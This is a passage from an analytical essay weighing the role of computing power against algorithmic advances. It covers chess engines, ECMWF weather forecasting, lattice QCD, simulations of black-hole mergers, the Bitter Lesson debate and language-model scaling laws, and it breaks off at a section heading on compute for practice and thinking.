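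In an interview with Zewe (2022), *Q&A*, Thompson said that NOAA's forecasts improve sharply whenever a big new computer arrives. Such jumps are harder to explain by a slow trend. The three-day result in the appendix supports his claim, but the results for four to seven days are too imprecise to test it. But he also said that users "must constantly redesign their algorithms" to exploit a machine that is 10 or 100 times more powerful, so a new computer may well bring a new method with it.

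Experiments on board games give cleaner evidence that compute alone can produce a logarithmic line. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, on Hex using the same method with varying amounts of compute. The Elo rating rose with the logarithm of training compute. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found the same pattern in Connect Four and Pentago. These experiments support the shape of Thompson and colleagues' line, but they can't show how much of the historical progress in chess came from compute.

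### Old chess programs on new machines

Chess is one of the few fields where people have actually run old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones.

Thompson and colleagues cite one such test, although its result is hard to reconcile with their 88%. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), hippke, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, estimated how well Stockfish 8, a leading chess program of 2016, would have played on old computers. A slower computer examines fewer positions in the same time, so hippke simulated slower computers by limiting the number of positions Stockfish could examine. These limited versions played each other and a series of older programs. Stockfish 8 reached world champion Garry Kasparov's level at the speed of a 486 home computer from 1994. Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat Kasparov in 1997, searched 200 million positions a second.

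A year later, in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, hippke repeated the estimate using Stockfish's actual speed on old processors, which moved the date to about 1997. The home-computer programs of the time didn't reach Kasparov's level until about 2006, so the better program made as much difference as nearly a decade of hardware progress.

These measurements also show that a better program can play far above the rating the regression predicts for its speed. On a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995, Stockfish 8 searches about 6,200 positions a second, for which the regression predicts a rating of about 2,000. By hippke's figures, it would play at nearly 2,980 with 22 seconds per move. At the regression's rate, closing that gap with hardware would take about 10,000 times the compute. The comparison is rough because the ratings come from different lists and the old machine had much less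 memory.

A single chess program gains less and less from each doubling of compute. The regression implies that halving the compute lowers the rating by about 73 Elo points, whatever the starting level. But when hippke repeatedly halved Stockfish 8's compute, the first halving lowered its rating by 14 points and the last by 335. The straight line in the historical data probably joins many single programs' curves, because programmers kept writing new programs that suited the faster machines.

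The reverse test measures more directly what compute contributed. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke (2021) took Rebel 6, a strong 1990s program rated 2,415 on a Pentium of its day, and gave it about 200 times the compute. It then played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13 on equal hardware, drawing 18 and losing the rest. From this score, hippke estimated Rebel's new rating at 2,689, a gain of 274 points, compared with the gain of about 557 that the regression would have predicted.

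Stockfish 13 had a rating of 3,630, so faster hardware closed 23% of the gap between the two programs and method accounts for the other 77%. Hardware accounted for a larger share over a shorter period. When hippke compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021, the eightfold increase in compute between typical home computers of those years closed between 30% and 50% of the gap, depending on the rating list. This is consistent with diminishing returns, since the old program gains less from each further increase in compute. No single percentage therefore describes the whole history of computer chess.

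These figures come from one person's tests of a few programs, many of them in fast games. Still, they are strong evidence against the idea that better methods contributed only the 12% that the regression leaves unexplained. Better methods have continued to help since then. According to Stockfish's developers, version 17 analyses games at least six times faster than version 14 at about the same quality, and version 19 gains up to 44 Elo points over its predecessor.

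But some of the improvements counted as method in these tests took computing power to produce. Stockfish 19 evaluates positions with a neural network trained on hundreds of billions of positions, and its developers test changes to the program by having it play thousands of games. This is a good example of Moravec's 1976 argument that researchers need computing power to find better methods. In related work from Thompson's group, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the measured gains from better AI algorithms to methods that help more as compute grows.

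Protein folding offers another test with a fixed method, in the appendix by Thompson and colleagues. The team behind Rosetta@home, a project that runs protein calculations on volunteers' computers, applied increasing amounts of compute to the same method. For the hardest proteins, the ones without a known relative to use as a template, each tenfold increase added 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is 0.3 points on the scale of 0 to 100, compared with 6.7 points in the main regression. For easier proteins, it added 0.6 to 0.8 points. (The text of the appendix speaks of 3% to 8%, but the table beside it doesn't support figures that large.)

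If 0.3 points is typical, more than nine tenths of the apparent effect of compute on hard proteins came from changes in method. Rosetta may have gained unusually little from extra compute, and a newer method might gain much more. Even so, the regression would have greatly overestimated the benefit of buying more computers for Rosetta.

### Measurements in other fields

No one seems to have repeated the five regressions, but other researchers have measured the returns to compute in different ways, mostly by counting papers and citations.

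Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, examined 13,921 conference papers on language processing from 2020 to 2025. For papers that named their graphics chips (GPUs), they calculated the combined speed of the largest set each paper reported. They compared papers on the same topic from the same year, so a shared upward trend can't explain the result. Ten times the computing speed was associated with a citation rank 3.5 percentile points higher, and adding hardware to the statistical model raised the share of citation variation it explained (R²) by less than half a percentage point. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the top 20% of papers by computing speed had 84% to 90% of the total speed but only 27% to 32% of the citations.

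*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) similarly finds that compute gives researchers on large AI models an advantage but doesn't guarantee influence. This is weaker evidence against the value of compute than it may seem, because percentiles only rank papers against each other. If everyone's hardware became ten times faster and the whole field advanced, the average percentile wouldn't change. Chen and colleagues also know only which chips a team had, not how long it ran them.

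Apon, Ngo and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Effect of High Performance Computing Capabilities*, found that universities with their own supercomputers produce more research for their size in chemistry, civil engineering, physics and history, but not in computer science, economics or English. HPCwire's *Making the Case for HPC Just Got Easier* (2015) reports that chemistry departments with access to a top supercomputer were twice as efficient as those without, and civil engineering departments were 35% more efficient. Few historians need a supercomputer, so part of the advantage may arise because well-run or wealthy universities are more likely to own one.

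Individual researchers differ in the same way. *Computers and Science* (2026), a draft study of how computers spread through the sciences, finds that scientists who adopted computers received 4.3 times as many citations as those who didn't, even after adjusting for observable differences. To get around the remaining differences between researchers, the study compares universities that adopted computers at different times, and subjects that relied on numerical work to different degrees before computers existed. Its citation data suggest that computers often opened up research that scientists already understood in principle but lacked the tools to carry out. McCarthy's test would predict a large return to compute in such cases.

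## Physics simulations: what faster machines opened and what needed a new method

For many physics problems, scientists have known the equations for decades and lacked only a practical way to solve them. Faster computers have helped with some of these problems much more than with others. Weather forecasts improved steadily as computers got faster. Calculations of how quarks form protons stalled around 2001, but better algorithms fixed the problem within a few years. Simulations of colliding black holes failed on supercomputers throughout the 1990s, then succeeded on ordinary clusters after physicists rewrote the equations.

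### Weather on a grid

The atmosphere is a fluid that obeys the standard equations for fluid motion and heat. To solve them, a forecasting program divides the air into cells and stores the temperature, wind, pressure and moisture of each one. It computes how neighbouring cells affect each other over a short time step, updates every cell, and repeats this until it reaches the day being forecast.

Halving the width of the cells quadruples the number needed to cover the globe. The time step usually has to be halved too, because simple schemes become unstable when air crosses more than one cell in a step. The work therefore rises eightfold, or sixteenfold if the layers of cells also become half as thick.

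The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began issuing forecasts in August 1979. According to Thompson and colleagues, its grid spacing fell from 210 km that year to 9 km in 2016. Each halving of the spacing takes eight times the work, so making the grid 23 times finer takes about 12,700 times the work. At the Moore's law pace, computers would have become about 27 million times faster over those 37 years, so the finer grid used only a small part of that growth.

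According to ECMWF's history of its model, much of the rest went into other improvements. The model has grown from 15 layers of cells to 137, and ECMWF now runs 51 forecasts at once from slightly different starting conditions to find out how uncertain the outlook is. Together with the finer grid, these changes multiply the work by about six million. The model now also includes the ocean, sea ice and waves. As a result, the resolution has doubled only about every eight years, instead of the four and a half that growth at the pace of Moore's law would have allowed.

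The spacing is still about 9 km, according to ECMWF's current specifications, but all 51 forecasts now use it. ECMWF's model also produces a daily global forecast at 4.4 km on some of Europe's largest supercomputers, as part of the EU's Destination Earth project.

Finer grids take a lot of computation for the improvement they bring. ECMWF's 2016 upgrade reduced the grid spacing of its main forecast from 16 km to 9 km, which requires about 5.6 times the computation. *New forecast model cycle brings highest-ever resolution* reports that Europe's weather became predictable up to half a day further ahead, and part of that gain came from other improvements released at the same time.

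Many meteorologists want weather models with a 1 km grid. A thunderstorm or a mountain valley can fit inside a 9 km cell, so the program can't compute it directly and has to estimate its average effect with a formula. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a 1 km model with 200 layers and 100 variables would need 2,000 times as much computing power. Going from a 9 km grid to a 1 km grid alone accounts for a factor of 729. Increasing computing power 2,000 times takes eleven doublings, which would take 16 years at the Moore's law pace but 44 years at the recent pace of the fastest supercomputers.

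Scientists have already run such models, but not as routine forecasts. ECMWF's *A baseline for global weather and climate simulations at 1 km resolution* describes a simulation of four months of global weather on Summit, then the world's fastest supercomputer. In 2025, researchers used the Swiss supercomputer Alps to simulate the atmosphere, ocean, land and carbon cycle together at 1.25 km. Russo (2025) reports that this was possible partly because computer scientists had made the most demanding part of the code more efficient. The World Meteorological Organization's *Kilometre-Scale Modelling of the Earth System* rates software and efficiency gains as at least as important as new hardware for such models.

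Methods mattered in routine weather forecasting too. ECMWF adopted a scheme that traces the air at each grid point back to where it came from. The scheme remains stable even when air crosses several grid cells in one time step, so the model can take longer steps and needs less computation. Between 2006 and 2008, ECMWF also revised its formula for convection, the rising of warm air that produces thunderstorms. ECMWF's history describes this as a significant breakthrough in predictive skill. The grid spacing stayed at 25 km throughout, so the improvement did not come from a finer grid.

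### How far ahead chaos allows forecasts

Even a perfect model would start from imperfect measurements, and in a chaotic system like the atmosphere small errors grow exponentially. Suppose that the starting error is e, that it doubles every d days, and that a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches E. The forecast is then useful for

d × log2(E/e) days.

If errors in a weather forecast double every d days, halving the starting error adds d days of useful forecasts, however accurate the measurements already are. When errors double every day, ten more days of useful forecasts require starting conditions about a thousand times more accurate. Computers help combine measurements into a consistent picture of the atmosphere, but much of that accuracy would have to come from satellites, balloons and weather stations.

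The usual estimate is that weather can be predicted at most two weeks ahead. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace this estimate to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early model of the global atmosphere.

The formula above sets no absolute limit, because better measurements could always add more days. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the atmosphere does have such a limit. Errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large weather systems, and they spread to the larger scales. Measuring ever smaller eddies therefore gains less and less time. If eliminating the errors at one scale added five days, and each smaller scale added half as much as the one before, perfect measurements at every scale would add only ten days. Physicists call this "the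 real butterfly effect", a term that *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026) credits to Tim Palmer.

More recent estimates of the limit on useful weather forecasts are slightly above two weeks. Vonich and Hakim cite a 2019 study in which reducing errors in the starting conditions to a tenth of today's level would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. In simulations detailed enough to include storm clouds, errors level off after 17 days at middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. The average of many forecasts can have some skill for about 23 days, because random errors partly cancel.

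Vonich and Hakim challenge the limit. They used GraphCast, a model that learned to predict weather from past records, and made two forecasts for every day of 2020. They compared each forecast with the weather that followed and repeatedly adjusted its starting conditions to reduce the error. Ten days into the forecasts, the error was 86% lower on average. In 61 cases, they adjusted the starting conditions to fit 32 days of weather, and these forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days.

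Vonich and Hakim present the result as proof that a model can follow the real atmosphere for about a month if it starts from the right conditions. They think this suggests that large-scale weather is predictable for at least that long. The method can't be used to forecast the weather, because the adjustments require knowing the weather in advance.

The evidence is weaker than it looks because GraphCast's starting conditions contain more than ten million numbers, and tiny changes to them have large effects weeks later. The procedure therefore has many ways to bring a forecast closer to the right answer.

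Vonich and Hakim reply that the weather they fitted contains about 64 times as many numbers as the starting conditions, and that the average adjustment makes physical sense because it strengthens the large overturning circulation in the tropics. But when they gave the adjusted starting conditions to a second learned model, Pangu-Weather, its error after four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Some of the difference arises because Pangu-Weather can use only part of the adjusted information. Much of the adjustment probably compensates for GraphCast's errors.

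Learned models may also be more predictable than the atmosphere. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, tested four versions of Pangu-Weather, which forecast in steps of 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. Tiny errors grow slowly in the 24-hour version, and its forecasts stay useful for 9.3 days. In the 1-hour version they grow almost as fast as in a physics-based model, and forecasts stay useful for 2.0 days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that learned models miss the butterfly effect because their training data leave out small, fast motions, and that this omission is a major reason why they forecast so well.

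GraphCast's data leave out such motions too, so a month-long fit in GraphCast can't show that the real atmosphere has no forecast limit near two weeks. Vonich and Hakim suggest instead that small-scale errors may hardly affect the large-scale weather. A convincing test would be to find better starting conditions without knowing the outcome, which nobody has yet done for a month-long forecast.

### Lattice QCD and the Berlin wall

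Protons and neutrons are made of quarks held together by particles called gluons. Quantum chromodynamics (QCD) is the theory of the force that binds them. At high energies this force is weak, and physicists can calculate its effects as a series of ever smaller corrections. But inside a proton the force is so strong that the corrections don't shrink.

In 1974 Kenneth Wilson proposed another approach, lattice QCD, which replaces continuous space and time with a four-dimensional grid. Quarks sit on the grid points and gluons on the links between them. A computer generates many random arrangements of the gluon field, favouring the more probable ones, and averages over them to calculate quantities such as the proton's mass.

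Each grid point interacts only with its neighbours, so the work divides well among many processors, and physicists built parallel computers for it. One of them, Japan's CP-PACS, was the world's fastest computer in November 1996. Dongarra and Keyes describe how another, built at Columbia University, led to IBM's Blue Gene supercomputers.

Quarks take the most computation. To include their effect, the program has to solve an enormous system of linear equations at every small step from one arrangement to the next. It starts from a guess and improves it in rounds. Ukawa (2015) explains in *Kenneth Wilson and lattice QCD* that the number of rounds is inversely proportional to the quark mass, so the extremely light up and down quarks in protons require many rounds.

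For two decades, physicists saved work by using quarks that were too heavy and extrapolating the results to the real masses. Many also ignored the quark-antiquark pairs that constantly appear and vanish. In 2000, a calculation that took half a year on the CP-PACS computer showed that simulations without the pairs could not match the known particle masses to better than 5% to 10%. CP-PACS was fast enough to reveal this error, but not to include the pairs at realistic quark masses.

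Wilson had expected useful contact with experiments to take a long time. At a 1989 symposium on Capri, he said it would require "both a 10^8 increase in computing power AND spectacular algorithmic advances", as quoted in Jansen's *Lattice QCD* (2008). By Jansen's figures, the computers of the time ran at 10 to 100 billion FLOP/s, so a 10^8 increase meant at least an exaflop/s.

At a conference in Berlin in 2001, Akira Ukawa presented a formula for the cost, which also appears in Ukawa (2010), in *Lattice QCD at the Turning Point*. For a given number of gluon arrangements, the cost is proportional to

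(1/m)^6 × L^5 × (1/a)^7.

Here L is the width of the simulated box, a is the grid spacing and m is the mass of the pion, the lightest particle made of quarks. Physicists use the pion mass to describe how heavy the simulated quarks are, because its square is roughly proportional to the quark mass. Doubling the width of the box takes 32 times as much computation, and halving the spacing takes 128 times as much.

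The formula takes a pion of 500 MeV as its reference (MeV is a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass). The real pion has a mass of about 135 MeV, 3.7 times smaller. Since 3.7^6 is about 2,600, a simulation with realistic quarks would need about 2,600 times as much computing as one at the reference mass. At the pace of Moore's law, computers would take 17 years to become that much faster. On a chart, the computing required rose so steeply toward the real pion mass that physicists called the rise the "Berlin wall".

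### How the wall came down

Several new algorithms reduced the computation needed within a few years. One, by Martin Lüscher, divides the grid into blocks and separates the quarks' effects within each block from their effects between blocks. The effects between blocks take the most work to compute but are much weaker, so the program can update them less often. Ukawa estimates that this makes the calculation 10 to 50 times faster.

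*HMC algorithm with multiple time scale integration and mass preconditioning* describes a method that performs about as well without blocks. It first computes the effect of artificially heavy quarks, which takes little computation, and then corrects for the difference between heavy and light quarks. The correction is small, so the program can update it less often. A comparison in *The Rational Hybrid Monte Carlo Algorithm* shows that the amount of computation the improved algorithms need depends much less on the quark mass than the 2001 estimate suggested.

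Another advance made the equations easier to solve. The solver is slow for light quarks because a few patterns in the quark field converge very slowly. The method in Lüscher's *Deflation acceleration of lattice QCD simulations* (2007) handles those patterns separately, which leaves the solver with a much easier problem. In Jansen's comparison, the computation required then barely rises as the quarks get lighter, until their mass falls below about 5 MeV. The measurements stop at 20 MeV, so the curve below that is an extrapolation.

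By 2008, Jansen estimated that the computation required grew as the first or second power of the inverse quark mass, or the second to fourth power of the inverse pion mass. Lowering the pion mass from 500 MeV to its real value would then take 14 to 190 times as much computation, instead of 2,600 times. Jansen warned that these exponents were uncertain.

That year, a collaboration of physicists from Budapest, Marseille and Wuppertal calculated the masses of the proton and other light particles with quark-antiquark pairs included. They simulated pions as light as about 200 MeV and extrapolated to the real pion mass, and their results agreed with experiment. A Japanese group simulated pions of 156 MeV the same year. By 2010, according to Ukawa, machines running at around 100 teraflop/s (100 trillion FLOP/s) could easily simulate the real pion mass.

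### Algorithms or Moore's law

Jansen considers better algorithms the major factor in this progress, ahead of faster machines and better formulations of the theory. Boriçi (2015), in *Lattice QCD and the Balkan physicists contribution*, says Moore's law made the 2008 calculation possible but calls algorithmic advances "at least as important", particularly since about 2000.

These views are compatible if they describe different periods. The first simulations, around 1980, needed about a million FLOP/s, and the 2008 calculation ran on a machine of about 100 teraflop/s, a 100-million-fold increase. That is far more than anyone attributes to the new algorithms. But CP-PACS, one of the leading machines for this work around 2001, had a peak speed of 0.6 teraflop/s. The 2008 machine was about 170 times faster, well short of the factor of 2,600 in Ukawa's formula.

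The algorithms made up the difference. *Recent Progress in Lattice QCD* (2009) puts their contribution at a factor of 20 to 30, for a total speedup of 3,400 to 5,100 times when combined with the faster hardware. Without them, computers would have needed to be another 15 times faster, which would take about six years at the Moore's law pace. This rough estimate suggests that faster hardware alone would eventually have broken through the wall.

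Wilson was too pessimistic about hardware. Realistic simulations arrived on machines of a few hundred teraflop/s, which were thousands of times faster than those of 1989 but far short of 100 million times faster. He was right that the field also needed much better algorithms.

Simulations at the real quark masses have since become routine, and they now affect tests of fundamental physics. For years, the muon, a heavy relative of the electron, seemed slightly more magnetic than theory predicted, a possible sign of unknown particles. In 2025 an international group of theorists based the most difficult part of the prediction on lattice QCD instead of data from other experiments, and the prediction then agreed with the measurements. Fermilab's final measurement, published that year, was about four times as precise as the prediction, so a stricter test will require a more precise prediction.

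Atomic nuclei are harder to simulate because a direct calculation has to consider every way of pairing up identical quarks, and the number of pairings grows factorially. Helium-4 has six up and six down quarks at each end of the calculation, which gives 6! × 6!, or 518,400, pairings. Ukawa's group used symmetries to reduce this to 1,107. For carbon-12, the count before any such reduction is about 4 × 10^31. At one operation per pairing, LineShine would need nearly 600,000 years, so physicists need methods that avoid listing the pairings.

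### Colliding black holes

Einstein's equations of general relativity describe how two black holes orbit each other, merge and send out gravitational waves, but nobody has found an exact solution for this process. The problem became urgent in the 1990s because the United States was building LIGO, a pair of gravitational-wave detectors, and physicists wanted to know what signals to expect.

In 1993 the US National Science Foundation began funding the Binary Black Hole Grand Challenge Alliance, through which several universities tried to simulate the merger of two black holes on supercomputers. They simulated head-on collisions and a single black hole moving across a grid. But in realistic mergers the black holes spiral into each other, and the programs crashed long before a simulated pair could complete its last orbits and merge.

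The main problem was the form of the equations. Some of them describe how space changes over time, while others, called constraints, must hold at every moment. In exact mathematics, a solution that satisfies the constraints at the start continues to satisfy them. But a computer makes small errors, and in the standard form of the equations those errors could grow exponentially until the program crashed.

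A finer grid does little to extend a simulation whose error grows exponentially. In a common type of scheme, doubling the resolution cuts the initial error to a quarter but takes 16 times the work, because the grid is finer in three dimensions and the time steps are shorter. If the error grows at a fixed exponential rate, the simulation can then run for only two more doublings of the error before it fails. Twenty more doublings would take about a trillion times the compute. The gain could be even smaller, because a finer grid also allows shorter ripples, which can grow faster in the standard equations.

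In 2005, Frans Pretorius completed the first simulation of two black holes that orbit, merge and settle into one. He used a form of Einstein's equations in which each resembles the ordinary wave equation, and added terms that make violations of the constraints die away. He also left the black holes' interiors out of the calculation, which is safe because nothing inside can affect the outside.

A few months later, groups at the University of Texas at Brownsville and at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center independently succeeded with a different method. Physicists had developed a more stable form of the equations in the 1990s, and both groups used it. They also let the points representing the black holes move across the grid, whereas earlier programs had held them fixed. Other groups could make this change to their existing programs fairly easily, and many soon simulated mergers.

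These simulations ran on ordinary clusters, but ordinary clusters were powerful by 2005. The processors that Ukawa's colleagues bought for a lattice QCD computer at about that time each had a peak speed of 5.6 billion FLOP/s. A hundred of them would have been about nine times as fast as the top supercomputer of 1993. The new methods might therefore have been impractical when the Grand Challenge began. Still, supercomputers as fast as those hundred processors had existed for years before 2005, and no one had successfully simulated a merger on them.

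Once the methods worked, computing power became the limit again. When one black hole has a tenth of the other's mass, a simulation takes roughly a hundred times as much computation as one of an equal-mass pair, because the smaller black hole requires a finer grid and shorter time steps, and the pair takes about ten times as many orbits to merge. When LIGO first detected gravitational waves in September 2015, physicists could compare the signal with simulated mergers, and it matched two black holes of about 36 and 29 times the mass of the Sun.

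### Where the errors come from

Researchers can check whether a field mainly lacks compute by running the same program on a coarse grid and then on a finer one. Weather models generally improve on the finer grid. Lattice QCD results approach a stable value, and physicists could use Ukawa's formula to estimate how much more compute they needed. Both fields pass McCarthy's test because their programs worked but were too slow or too coarse. The black-hole programs of the 1990s failed it because they crashed on every grid that the available computers could handle.

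Dongarra and Keyes write that better hardware typically changes the constants in the formula for a computation's running time, while better algorithms can change the exponents. In lattice QCD, faster hardware could have delivered the same gains as the better exponents, but some years later. For the black-hole programs, a trillionfold increase in compute would have taken 60 years at the pace of Moore's law and might still not have been enough.

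Exponentially growing errors also limit weather forecasts. Physicists eliminated the error growth in the black-hole simulations by rewriting the equations, because the form of the equations had caused it. They can't do the same for weather, where the growth comes from the atmosphere itself. Even with a perfect program and an unlimited computer, forecasters would need better measurements to predict further ahead.

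## Machine learning as the strongest case for compute

Unlike weather or colliding black holes, recognising a face or translating a sentence has no known equations to solve. In machine learning, programmers write a general program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training procedure adjusts these until the program does well on examples. More compute allows more parameters and more examples, and results have kept improving as compute has grown.

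### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit compute beat methods built on human knowledge "by a large margin". Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error.

The essay has four main cases. Chess programmers tried for years to capture how people understand the game, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 mainly by searching very deeply. Go followed twenty years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical models beat programs with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Vision researchers once programmed computers to look for edges and simple shapes such as cylinders, but neural networks trained on images have since replaced nearly all of that work.

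Sutton's explanation is that researchers plan as if compute were fixed. On a fixed machine, adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program, and it produces results within a typical project. Soon afterwards, much more compute becomes available. If the added knowledge helps as much as a tenfold increase in compute, hardware growing at the Moore's law pace provides that increase in five years.

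But faster machines help both kinds of program, so hardware growth alone can't explain why the general one wins. The argument holds only if programs built on human knowledge also gain less from each increase in computing power. Sutton says they do, because the added knowledge complicates them and their progress eventually levels off. His evidence is the four cases, which he picked because they fit, and he gives no measurements.

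Later chess history also fits Sutton's lesson. In 2023, Stockfish's developers removed the last of its hand-written rules for judging positions because a neural network judged them better. But hippke's test of the old program Rebel 6 on faster hardware showed that compute alone was far from enough. Sutton himself says in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that AI needs "fancy algorithms", as long as they scale with computation, so his lesson is mostly advice about which methods to look for.

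### How much human design remains

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to the essay within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. His best example is convolution, the technique behind the image networks that Sutton praised. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so it doesn't have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner. People designed this feature into the network, and Brooks thinks learning it from examples would take many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the network's structure and label the training images. He concludes that human ingenuity has shifted to different parts of the work and that Sutton overlooked it.

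The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is another human invention. Google researchers introduced it in 2017. Earlier language networks processed a passage one word at a time, whereas a Transformer compares all the words in the passage with each other at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel.

A 2020 Google experiment tested how much such design matters by applying a Transformer to images, with almost no built-in knowledge of how images are laid out. The Transformer did worse than comparable convolutional networks after training on 1.3 million images, but at least as well after training on 300 million, and it needed less compute to train. The built-in knowledge had been a substitute for data, and it lost its value once there was enough data. This supports Sutton on the direction of progress, but it doesn't answer Brooks's broader point,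 because somebody still had to invent the Transformer, and extra compute would not have turned an older network into one.

Brooks also objected that the approach was becoming too expensive, with Moore's law slowing and only large companies able to afford the training. Training is expensive, but that hasn't stopped progress so far, because companies have been willing to spend several times more each year. He was also right that people learn from far fewer examples than these models do. *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026) puts the gap at a factor of a million.

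Sutton isn't sure that language models fit his lesson. In Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he grants that they use massive computation but says they are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", since they learn from what people have written. He expects that they will reach the limits of that text and that systems that learn from their own experience will overtake them. When Patel suggests that such learning could start from a language model, Sutton answers that this could work in principle, but that in practice researchers have always become too attached to human knowledge.

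Companies have since gained a great deal from the combination Patel describes, especially in mathematics and programming, which counts somewhat against Sutton's forecast. But Sutton had already treated mathematics separately, because a program can compute the consequences of mathematical assumptions but has to learn about the physical world from experience. He also calls the bitter lesson an observation about one period of history, which need not hold for the next 70 years.

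### How scaling laws work

Scaling laws put numbers on the benefit of compute. They are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs.

A language model does most of its learning in pretraining, where it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in existing text. Its error, usually called the loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in seven would have an error of ln 7, or about 1.95. The simplest scaling law is

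error = E + A × C^(−a)

Here C is the training compute, and E is the irreducible error, which no amount of compute removes because a sentence can often continue in several ways. The rest is the reducible error. Its scale is set by A, and the exponent a determines how fast it falls, since each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by 10^(−a).

To fit the formula, researchers train a series of small models with different amounts of compute and measure each model's error on text that it hasn't seen. They then look for the values of E, A and a that come closest to all the measurements. Many use a version with the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D instead of compute:

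error = E + A1/N^α + A2/D^β

Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so with a fixed compute budget, a larger model has to be trained on less text. As the budget grows, the best split between model size and text makes both terms shrink at the same rate, and the exponent for compute is a = αβ/(α + β).

*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) describes the standard fitting procedure. A computer starts from about 4,500 combinations of the five unknown numbers, adjusts each to reduce the mismatch with the measurements, and keeps the best result.

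Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the first influential scaling laws for language models in 2020. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), they found an exponent of 0.050 for compute, which held over many orders of magnitude. They advised using most of any extra compute for larger models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and training data should grow equally fast, at about 20 tokens per parameter. By that standard, OpenAI had trained GPT-3, its largest model of 2020, on far too little text. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) refitted Hoffmann's data and corrected the exponent for training data from 0.28 to 0.37.

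### What it takes to halve the error

Halving the reducible error takes 2^(1/a) times the compute. With a = 0.05, that is 2^20, or about a million times. Training compute has recently grown fivefold a year, and at that pace it would take almost nine years to grow that much.

The outlook may be much less discouraging, because the exponent of 0.05 comes from fits that omit E and so treat all of the error as reducible. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compares published results and finds that nearly all studies get about 0.05 this way. Hoffmann's fit includes E and gives an exponent of 0.154 for the reducible part. Halving that part takes about 90 times the compute, or less than three years of growth. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) warn that omitting E can make exponents look less than half their true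 size.

Fits with and without an irreducible error, E, can agree over the range of the experiments but make very different predictions beyond it. Hoffmann's main model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. His formula gives it an error of 1.94, of which 1.69 is irreducible. With a million times the compute, the error would fall to 1.72. Under a law without E, it would fall from the same starting point to 0.97.

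Nobody can measure E directly, and the data determine it only loosely. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules*, the exponent for one set of training runs varied from 0.048 to 0.074, depending on how large an E the researchers allowed. Halving the reducible error would therefore take anywhere from about 12,000 to nearly two million times as much compute. Mlodozeniec and Frei extended curves fitted to four published sets of training runs to 300 times the largest run. Among curves that fitted the data equally well, estimates of the compute needed to reach a given error differed by factors of 14 to 146. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found published scaling laws hard to reproduce, and those based on small models unreliable.

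Careful forecasts can still work. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) discusses measurements published by OpenAI in which error on unseen computer code kept falling from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra.

The benefit of extra compute depends heavily on the kind of data. *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) fits a law to models of gene activity in single cells, with exponents of 0.81 for parameters and 0.57 for data. If compute is again proportional to N × D, halving the reducible error takes only about eight times as much compute. *Predict before you train* (2026) reports exponents of 0.225 and 0.059 for models of particle collisions, which would require nearly three million times as much. Both laws come from small models, so neither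 is a safe guide to very large ones. Still, they give a biologist with the first law good reason to ask for a bigger computer, and a physicist with the second to look for another method or other data.

It is not clear why errors follow power laws. A popular explanation is that the data contain power laws, as when a few words are very common and most are rare. But when Barkeshli and colleagues trained small Transformers on random walks through a random network that had no such pattern, the errors still followed scaling laws.

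### Why small falls in error matter

A fall in error from 1.94 to 1.92 can reflect a large improvement in reasoning, because the error is an average over all tokens, and many tokens are either easy to predict or a matter of chance. Suppose that one token in a hundred determines whether an argument is correct, and that a better model raises the probability of getting that token right from 10% to 90%. The average error then falls by only ln(9)/100, or about 0.02.

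Long tasks magnify small differences in accuracy. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a hundred steps without a mistake 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time.

Language models have become much more capable. In 2019, OpenAI's GPT-2 had trouble keeping a page of text consistent. In late 2026, the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies, and they have proved famous mathematical conjectures. A scaling law for the error doesn't show which abilities will appear or when.

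Pretraining error does not determine how capable a finished model is. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining error but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

### Compute for practice and for thinking

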